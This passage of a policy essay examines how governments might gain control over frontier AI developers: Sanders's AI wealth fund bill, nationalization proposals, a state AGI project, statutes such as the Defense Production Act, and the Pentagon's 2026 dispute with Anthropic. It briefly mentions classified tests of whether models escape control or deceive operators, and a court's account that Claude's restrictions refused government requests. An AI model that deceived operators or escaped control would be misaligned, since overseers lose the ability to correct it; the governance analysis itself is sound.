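U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public stake in AI companies that carries real control. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax, paid in newly issued shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. The tax would give a public fund half of each company. Companies that also run other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business within 90 days. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

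A seven-member commission would cast all of the fund's votes and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. These directors could lawfully put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. The fund would own half of every class of shares, so founders could not easily keep control through a special class like Anthropic's.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but could not pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it. In practice it would usually win, because many shareholders don't vote. If the others cast 90% of their votes, the commission would have about 53% of the votes cast.

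Much therefore depends on who controls the commission. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate competing companies. These are serious safeguards, but if a court struck down the limit on dismissals, the president alone could gain great influence over every large AI company in the country.

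The bill would also give the public a financial interest in AI growth. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by a tenth, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. The commission could still vote for the rule, and Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but voters would see their payments fall.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

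### Engineers inside an agency, and a veto without shares

Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA are harder to place on this scale than any shareholder. The NSA is a favoured customer if they help analysts use the same Claude that a bank could buy and Anthropic can withdraw them at any time. The arrangement is operational integration if NSA officials set their tasks and they adapt models for missions that they may not discuss with colleagues at Anthropic, even though Anthropic still pays them. Public accounts don't show which description is right. In either case, the agency has a good chance of learning informally what the next model can do, whether or not a law requires Anthropic to report it.

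A government has release authority if it can halt any model's release, even if it owns nothing. By itself, that power only lets the government withhold models. Banning Quill's release doesn't give officials access to it, and the developer keeps the weights and can still use the model in-house.

But a developer that loses sales every week will make concessions to have a ban lifted. Officials could approve Quill on condition that an intelligence agency receives a copy, or that the model stops refusing the agency's requests. The government would then have early access or a compelled change without a law that provides for either. Something similar may have happened at Intel, where the government controlled money that the company needed and received a tenth of its shares.

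### Where a notice could make the difference

Notification can lead to appropriation only if knowing about a particular model changes what the government does. The link between such knowledge and ownership is weak. The Intel deal grew out of subsidies, and the AI proposals of June 2026 grew out of the companies' soaring value and public fear for jobs. Officials didn't need a confidential report to see any of these. Sanders's bill would apply to any AI company above a revenue threshold, whatever its models could do. Full ownership would also be slow and expensive. The Constitution requires compensation, and Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November, although *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the government might pay far less.

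Stakes the state already holds could also give it information. Sanders's representatives would sit on boards that discuss unreleased models, so the government could learn about Quill because it owned shares. Ownership would then come before disclosure, the reverse of the order critics fear. The Intel agreement rules this out by denying the government information rights.

Whether officials know about a particular model matters much more for early access, release authority, compelled changes and operational integration. Officials can seek any of these quickly and for a single model, and before a launch they may depend on the developer to learn that the model exists. Priority as a customer belongs in this group only when the government buys a model that is not yet on sale.

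Release authority fits the critics' fourth premise least well of these steps, because a government that only blocks Quill's release is restraining it, while the other steps let officials use it. Critics of notification should therefore worry most about early access that includes a copy of the weights, and about officials who can demand use of a model in exchange for approving its release.

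## Proposals for nationalization and a government-run AGI project

Despite the cost, some people want the state to own AI developers outright. Others want a government-run AGI project, a single state-directed programme to build the most advanced AI, possibly with private companies as contractors. Notification strengthens the case for either proposal only if that case depends on something a developer would report, such as Quill's hacking ability, rather than on the developer's finances.

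### Taking over for security

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government project to exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He did not think this required literal nationalization, since the companies might work for the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

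His main argument was that no private company can keep its models from Chinese intelligence, so a startup that built superintelligence would in effect be building it for the Chinese government too. He also thought that no chief executive should command superintelligence, which he expected to become the most powerful weapon in the world. Finally, he thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for decisions such as whether to delay a training run by three months when the safety tests are ambiguous and China may have stolen the previous model.

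By December 2026, the first half of this forecast had proved more accurate than the second. Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, would change officials' minds. Models with alarming hacking abilities arrived roughly on schedule, and the government responded with early access, restricted releases and a task force under the director of national intelligence. But the companies haven't merged, and Congress has shown no sign of providing trillions. The White House Accord leaves each company's board in charge of its safety controls. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028, but so far Cheng and Katzke's prediction of a gradual accumulation of controls has been more accurate.

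Reporting laws play no part in Aschenbrenner's account. Officials come to support a government project because scientists increasingly agree that AGI is near, because demonstrations scare them, or because they discover Chinese spies in the labs. Notification could still make the project start sooner, and Aschenbrenner would welcome that. He considers a government project inevitable, so he would rather officials had a couple of years to secure the labs and organize the work than rush in after the most important secrets have been stolen. He could therefore accept the critics' claim that notification hastens a takeover and still favour notification. He disagrees with their fifth premise, that the result is worse.

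A few months later, a congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, backed the idea. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated 19 November, makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

The proposal is milder than the comparison suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would stay private. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The commission, which studies the security effects of trade with China, wanted the programme in order to win a race. For that purpose, intelligence about Chinese labs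 matters more than a report on Quill, and a report that American developers were far ahead might even weaken the case for racing.

Cost is another reason to expect the government to contract with companies rather than run the whole effort itself. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US economic output at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year at today's scale. Private companies already spend several times that on frontier AI. A state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore have less money than the industry it was meant to outpace, unless it also absorbed the industry's funding.

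### Taking over for the public's benefit

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, start from the possibility that the AI business will fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Guardian, 23 August 2026), they point out that a frontier model is very expensive to train and loses its value within months. Free models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind, which keeps prices down. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore collapse even though many people find their products useful.

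If that happened, the government would take over both companies and split each in two. A public body like the federally funded national laboratories would develop the models. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no large payout, and researchers would earn civil-service pay or leave. The new labs would stop pursuing AGI and decide how much computing to use by weighing its cost against the public benefit.

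The economic reasoning is sound but incomplete. Competition can push a product's price far below its value to users, and public money can preserve something that investors would abandon. But the government could also pay for useful models through grants or purchases. If free models are only months behind, the public would lose less from a collapse than Schneier and Sanders fear. Their condition also looks remote while Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The proposal depends on the companies' finances. A confidential report that a developer had built a decisively powerful model would therefore count against it, because a company with such a model would have plenty to sell.

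The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a collapse. On 2 November 2026 he republished his October column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, because readers had taken the original for a plea to rescue the industry. One reader had told him that France made huge payments for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners of AI companies should get nothing, although the Constitution requires compensation, and proposed using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty because a handful of men he considers untrustworthy control a technology that they expect to wipe out white-collar jobs and that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone.

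Secrecy strengthens Ackerman's argument. He complains that people outside the labs cannot tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. They still could not tell if the labs confidentially notified an agency. Published reports could reassure them if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, and would strengthen his case if it did not.

### A bill that joins reporting to nationalization

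None of these proposals needs a notification duty, but a U.S. Senate bill links such a duty to nationalization. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, within 90 days of becoming law. Like California's SB 53, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

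Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over whatever it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not lawfully give anyone outside the company access to the model. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. At the minimum rate, a year of violations would cost $365 million, or about 0.04% of OpenAI's value in July 2026.

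The programme would run tests, some of them classified, to estimate how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary. It would give each developer a formal report on the results. Within 360 days, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year until the programme ended after seven years. The programme would also draft options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise".

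The bill sets a low threshold for superintelligence, covering any AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match people at most tasks and might be able to modify itself in ways that get around human control. Many researchers would call that AGI, so officials might be drafting plans for nationalization earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

The department would only propose options, and the bill gives it no power to take over a company. The stated aim is also restraint, which runs against the critics' fourth premise, that a government will exploit a capability more than restrain it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to stop the premature development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the clause for aiming at restraint, and its analyst took the mention of nationalization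 as proof that the senators were serious.

The duty to hand over weights gives critics a better argument than the clause on nationalization does. S. 2938 has no use limitation, a rule that would bar the state from using information given for one purpose for another. Nothing in the bill would stop the Energy Department from passing Quill's weights to an intelligence agency or require it to delete them after testing. The government could have a working copy of Quill years before anyone proposed nationalizing its developer, and an agency with that copy might see no reason to take over the company.

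MIRI also noticed that the bill doesn't require any disclosure before training or before a company uses a model in-house. The secretary could perhaps ask about such a model anyway, since the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, but would first have to know that the model existed. The government would get nearly everything about models on the verge of release but might get nothing about the ones a company keeps to itself, which an overseer who distrusts the company's leadership would most need to know about.

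The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. AGORA's entry, based on a copy collected in February 2026, lists it as proposed and not enacted. Like Senator Sanders's bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn seems to have adopted the same clause in her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported on 18 March that she had worked with the White House on the draft and expected further negotiation. According to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from her office, the draft contains an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938, the same duty to provide information on request and the same ban on release without compliance.

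That summary doesn't mention nationalization. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank hostile to the bill, objects that the draft directs the department "to study the nationalization of AI labs". The claim is plausible, because the passages of the draft quoted in The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* follow S. 2938 almost word for word. However, the magazine gives the fine as up to $1 million a day, while S. 2938 makes that the minimum. An earlier summary from Blackburn's office, from December 2025, also listed yearly progress reports from companies pursuing AGI, but the March summary leaves them out.

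The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that weights would be safe with the Energy Department. It counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. This record is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. A government that collected every developer's weights in one place would create a better target for spies than any single company, even though companies may be bad at keeping secrets.

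### How a state-run project would work

A Manhattan Project for AI would need rules that the original lacked. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine how to make such a project less dangerous. The paper takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development.

Suppose the project plans to train a successor to Quill. Before training, the technical staff present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low. A board must approve it by a supermajority. The staff need approval again after the main training run, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and each time the model gains access to new systems or data. A separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at every stage, and internal auditors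 look for weaknesses in the safety work.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt the training run by contacting a designated colleague. The person who stopped it might have to justify the decision within an hour. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt.

The technical teams would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever computing power grew by a set factor or a model showed an ability on a prepared list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a channel that US agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The problem that notification laws address would remain after a takeover,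 because officials in charge of a project don't automatically know what its engineers know, and managers under pressure to beat China have reasons to play down bad news.

Congress would give the board its authority by law. Its members would be civilian technical experts whose decisions would bind the project, whereas the existing safety board for nuclear weapons facilities can only make recommendations. Unlike competing companies, a single project could also set one list of conditions for pausing without worrying that a domestic rival would ignore them.

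Two weaknesses remain. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, so applying these rules honestly would probably mean long pauses. A project that Congress had founded to win a race would be under heavy pressure to waive the rules. The second weakness is that the board would rule only on technical safety. It could stop the training of Quill's successor, but it would have no say if officials used a safely trained model to spy on journalists. Such misuse of a single project by those who control it is outside the paper's scope.

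### An allied partnership

One way to limit that danger is to share control with other governments and with companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership that the United States would lead with allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one.

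| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to fuel a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield acknowledges that specialists disagree about these judgements. The allied project's advantage in limiting misuse depends on how much the allies could do. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions after consulting the others, who could object or leave. A threat to leave would be serious from the Netherlands or Taiwan, which supply essential chipmaking machines and chips, but weaker from countries that contribute mostly money.

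The partnership would start with a pilot, in which members would agree on funding, commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, and then train one frontier model in a heavily guarded data centre in the United States. If that went well, they would pay for a larger model every year or two. People in member countries could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organizations there could receive its weights. Belfield bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin builds the plane for the United States and several partner countries. Belfield puts the F-35's initial development cost at $400 billion, similar to the cost of computing for a training run a thousand times larger than the SB 53 threshold. The F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

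In a later phase, the remaining private and national projects would join the partnership. Chipmakers could sell their best chips preferentially, and eventually exclusively, to the partnership for a set period, so governments would not have to ban private training runs. Companies would keep their shares, offices and staff, but could train frontier models only inside the partnership. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a similar route for a purely American project, through the Defense Production Act, and notes that its feasibility is contested. Controlling chips may therefore be a cheaper way to centralize AI than buying companies, and governments could do it without being told what any particular model can do.

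### What a takeover could break

The obvious obstacle to buying the companies is their price. Belfield estimated in 2024 that nationalization at market prices would cost trillions of dollars. At the valuation it sought in November 2026, Anthropic alone would cost as much as running a $100 billion-a-year project for 14 years. Seizing the companies without paying would lead to long lawsuits and could hurt millions of savers, because technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

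A government might find it harder to acquire staff than shares. Work at a secure government site can require citizenship, intrusive background checks, permission to travel and long days in windowless rooms without a phone. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. They would be especially damaging in an industry that employs many foreigners.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, a former frontier lab engineer who writes as jhallard argues that much of a lab's knowledge is tacit. Experienced researchers have a feel for which experiments to trust and how to rescue a failing training run, and they couldn't write all of it down even if ordered to. They can also leave, because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many senior researchers are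 rich enough to quit on principle. Meta offered researchers from rival labs pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still hadn't caught up with the leaders when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

In the essay's imagined scenario, the government first compels a lab to supply an existing model, then its newest one, then a version that no longer refuses military requests. The lab takes twice as long as usual to deliver that version. Three or four key people resign within a month, and managers spend their time reorganizing teams. Investors begin to fear seizure, so the lab struggles to raise the money it has already promised to spend on computing. The government rescues it in return for board seats and classified work, which slow it further. Officials end up in control of a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

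The scenario is invented, and the lab in it is unwilling from the start. Researchers who believed their country was in danger might stay, and Aschenbrenner expects those asked to join to see it as a duty. The mechanism is still credible for a hostile takeover, particularly of one company while its competitors can still hire its staff. It is less convincing for a project that includes every leading lab, since dissatisfied researchers would have fewer places to go.

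jhallard also sees the staff's bargaining power shrinking as labs automate their own research. If 200 people are irreplaceable, a government that antagonizes them destroys what it wanted. If 15 executives supervise mostly automated work, it can replace or pressure the executives, as it knows how to do with defence contractors. A patient government might therefore wait and take control later at much lower cost, an outcome the essay calls "nationalization by patience". OpenAI already reports early signs of AI speeding up its own development, so this obstacle could weaken within a few years.

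Even at full strength, these obstacles protect a company better than they protect any one of its models. In jhallard's scenario, a model that the government has forced a lab to supply falls behind competing models within about three months, which makes it a poor foundation for a national AGI project. But an intelligence agency with a copy of Quill could find the flaws in hospital software in its first week, even if the developer's staff refused to help. Such an agency has the most to gain from early notice, because a copy is most useful before rivals have a comparable model and before anyone has repaired the software.

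## Legal powers to compel AI developers

People who fear appropriation assume that the government has the means to take control. No American statute specifically authorizes the government to take over an AI model. A president who wanted Quill would have to rely on laws Congress wrote for steel, weapons exports, foreign assets and computer parts. Each law requires officials to establish different facts, so a report from Quill's developer would help them much more under some laws than others.

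| Power | Trigger | What officials can order | What a report on Quill would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | The president considers a contract necessary for national defence | A company must accept the contract and perform it first | Which product to order |
| Defense Production Act, information demands | Officials need the information to administer the Act | Reports, inspections and sworn testimony | A reason to ask, and what to ask about |
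| Export controls | Foreign access would harm national security or foreign policy | No foreign access without a licence | Evidence of the danger |
| Emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | A block on dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Little, unless it names foreign users or investors |
| Patent secrecy | Publishing a patent application would harm national security | Silence about the invention | Little, because the application itself informs the government |
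| Supply-chain exclusion | Someone might sabotage or manipulate government systems | Removal of a supplier's products from government work | Details of the restrictions built into the model |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 grants the broadest power. Section 101 lets the president require any company capable of the work to accept a contract that promotes the national defence, and to perform it ahead of other contracts. Congress has defined national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an order for Quill to search hospital software for flaws would probably qualify. The Department of Defense places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. The supplier gets paid, and customers cannot sue it for damages over orders it has to delay.

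Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The company may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. The penalty for wilfully refusing a valid order is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

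Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials could use this power to reserve part of a data centre for government work, or to tell a cloud company which developer to serve first. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting civilian supply.

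Biden's 2023 reporting duty relied on the Act's information power in section 705, which covers reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony. Officials must first make sure that no other agency already has adequate data, so a reporting law that gave the government good information about Quill would make a demand under section 705 harder to justify. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose what it tells them unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. But they may use the information themselves, for example to decide which model to order under section 101.

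The Defense Production Act no longer allows the president to seize property. Congress included that power in 1950 but let it lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president order military supplies from a factory and seize the factory if its owner refuses. That law covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and a trained model probably isn't either.

### Whether a priority order could remove a model's restrictions

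The biggest unsettled question about the Defense Production Act is whether the government could use it to make a developer lift a model's restrictions. The answer probably depends on whether the developer forbids a use in its contract, runs a separate filter that blocks certain requests, or trains the model itself to refuse.

A contractual ban on certain uses is the easiest restriction for the government to challenge, because removing it doesn't change the product. Officials could argue that a power to require a contract is of little use if the supplier can attach any terms it likes. The developer could reply that the ban is one of its regular terms of sale. Section 101 covers whether a company must serve the government and in what order, but doesn't mention which uses a contract must allow.

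Removing a filter changes the service, though engineers may be able to do it quickly. Removing trained refusals can mean making a new version of the model, and the developer would have a good case that it doesn't supply that item. This argument would be harder for Anthropic to make than for most developers, because it already makes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. The government could say that it was ordering more of what Anthropic already supplies.

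Even a valid order would bind only the company. Section 101 exempts contracts of employment, so engineers who objected could resign.

A similar question reached the courts in 2016, when a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on a dead attacker's iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple objected that the Act did not authorize such an order and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so no higher court ruled.

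Since then, the Supreme Court has become less willing to find large new powers in old statutes. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little legal room to regulate open models. But judges defer to the president more readily on military supply. The government would have a fair chance of winning in court if it ordered a developer to supply an existing model without a contractual ban on certain uses. To order a developer to retrain a model, it would probably need a new law.

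### Export controls and emergency powers

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a product or technology reaches foreigners. It can impose this requirement by sending a letter to a single company, without issuing a general rule. In August 2022, such a letter stopped the chipmaker Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so a strict order on Quill's weights could prevent some of the developer's own foreign engineers from doing their work. An order about foreigners can also affect Americans if a developer cannot tell which of its users are foreigners. The department's June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable ended all public access to them.

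Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a developer challenging one would have mostly constitutional arguments. But export controls only let officials block a model's release, not order the developer to hand over a copy. The regulations also exclude published information, so an order would do little once a developer had posted a model's weights online.

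Notification would help officials more with this power than with any other compulsory power, because a letter to one company has to identify a particular item and a reason to control it. A report that an unreleased Quill writes working attacks on hospital networks would give officials both.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is less useful against an American developer. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Such an order could affect Quill's foreign customers and investors. The president can confiscate property only from foreigners who took part in hostilities or an attack against the United States. The Act also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a developer might argue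 that published weights qualify. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the Court would also resist reading it broadly against AI companies.

Officials have tried to use this Act to gather information as well as to block activities. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their computers.

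### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 links telling the government about a technology to government control of it more directly than any other American law. An inventor who applies for a patent has to describe the invention. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. Violating an order can lead to two years in prison. The inventor may claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any use the government makes of the invention.

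Quill's developer could avoid this by not applying for a patent. Companies usually protect weights and training methods as trade secrets, which require no application. A developer legally required to report a model does not have that option.

### Exclusion from government supply chains

Two statutes let the Defense Department bar a technology supplier that it considers a security risk. One of them, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that foreign suppliers would plant faults in military computers. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The defense secretary must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell Congress which milder measures officials considered.

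The other power is section 4713 of the procurement code, which the D.C. Circuit sets out in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It comes from a 2018 law, and other agencies can use it too. The risk it covers can come from "any person", not just an adversary, and includes manipulating a product to deny or disrupt its use. The agency must normally warn the supplier and hear its reply before acting, but can act immediately if national security is urgently at stake.

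Neither statute gives the government a supplier's product. They are useful for coercion because a company may give way to avoid losing military customers.

### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power. A presidential order has to rest on a statute or the Constitution, and Truman's rested on neither. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval and weakest when acting against its will. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and rejected the idea.

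*Youngstown* is the main legal obstacle to seizing an AI developer by executive order. It offers much less protection to a company when the government stops buying its products. Anthropic relied on the case in 2026 to challenge Trump's instruction that every federal agency stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost everything else but rejected this claim. She wrote that Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

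If Congress did authorize a seizure, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would require the government to pay "just compensation" but would not forbid the seizure. The clause also covers trade secrets, which the Supreme Court held to be property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had objected that regulators were disclosing its test data and using it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that Monsanto could claim compensation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted before or after.

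The date mattered because of the promise, so the wording of a notification law matters too. If the law promised that officials would use reports on Quill only to assess its safety, the developer could seek payment from an agency that used one to copy the model. Without such a promise, its claim would be weaker. The developer could still argue that its case differs from Monsanto's, because the Court reasoned that Monsanto had given up its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, and in 2015 it declined to treat the right to sell raisins as a government favour of that kind.

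The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions, and may also limit their power to dictate what a model says. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. A developer could argue that training a model to refuse some requests is a similar choice. The comparison is weaker for a military model whose answers the public never sees. Due process protects a developer's business and reputation by requiring the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes something away, with the main exception being emergencies.

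### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Several of these powers and limits came up in the dispute over Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. According to Lin's order, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

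In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

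Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

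Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

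Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so it remains undecided whether the government can use it to force the removal of a model's restrictions. At the meeting he had said that the department had many other suppliers, so it had little need to force Anthropic. He may also have wanted to avoid a test case. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned on the day of the deadline that the department's plans could start a massive legal fight.

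The formal designation followed on 3 March, under both supply-chain statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress requires suppliers to bring challenges under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit.

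#### Two courts, two answers

In San Francisco, Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. She left the department free to change suppliers by ordinary means. In Washington on 8 April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The panel accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and called the legal questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it gave more weight to keeping judges from managing how the military obtains AI during a war than to one company's losses.

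In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing and had misused section 3252, which she read as a law about covert sabotage. Hegseth's order to contractors was so far outside any statute that the government's lawyers did not defend it. Michael responded in early September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because the designation under section 4713 was still in force.

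On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Its ruling conflicts with Lin's partly because section 4713, unlike the law Lin applied, does not require an adversary. The courts also disagreed about the facts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a dispute about its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether it would work when needed. Lin had found that the refusals the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. She wrote that on the military's systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off, and that its two bans existed only as written terms.

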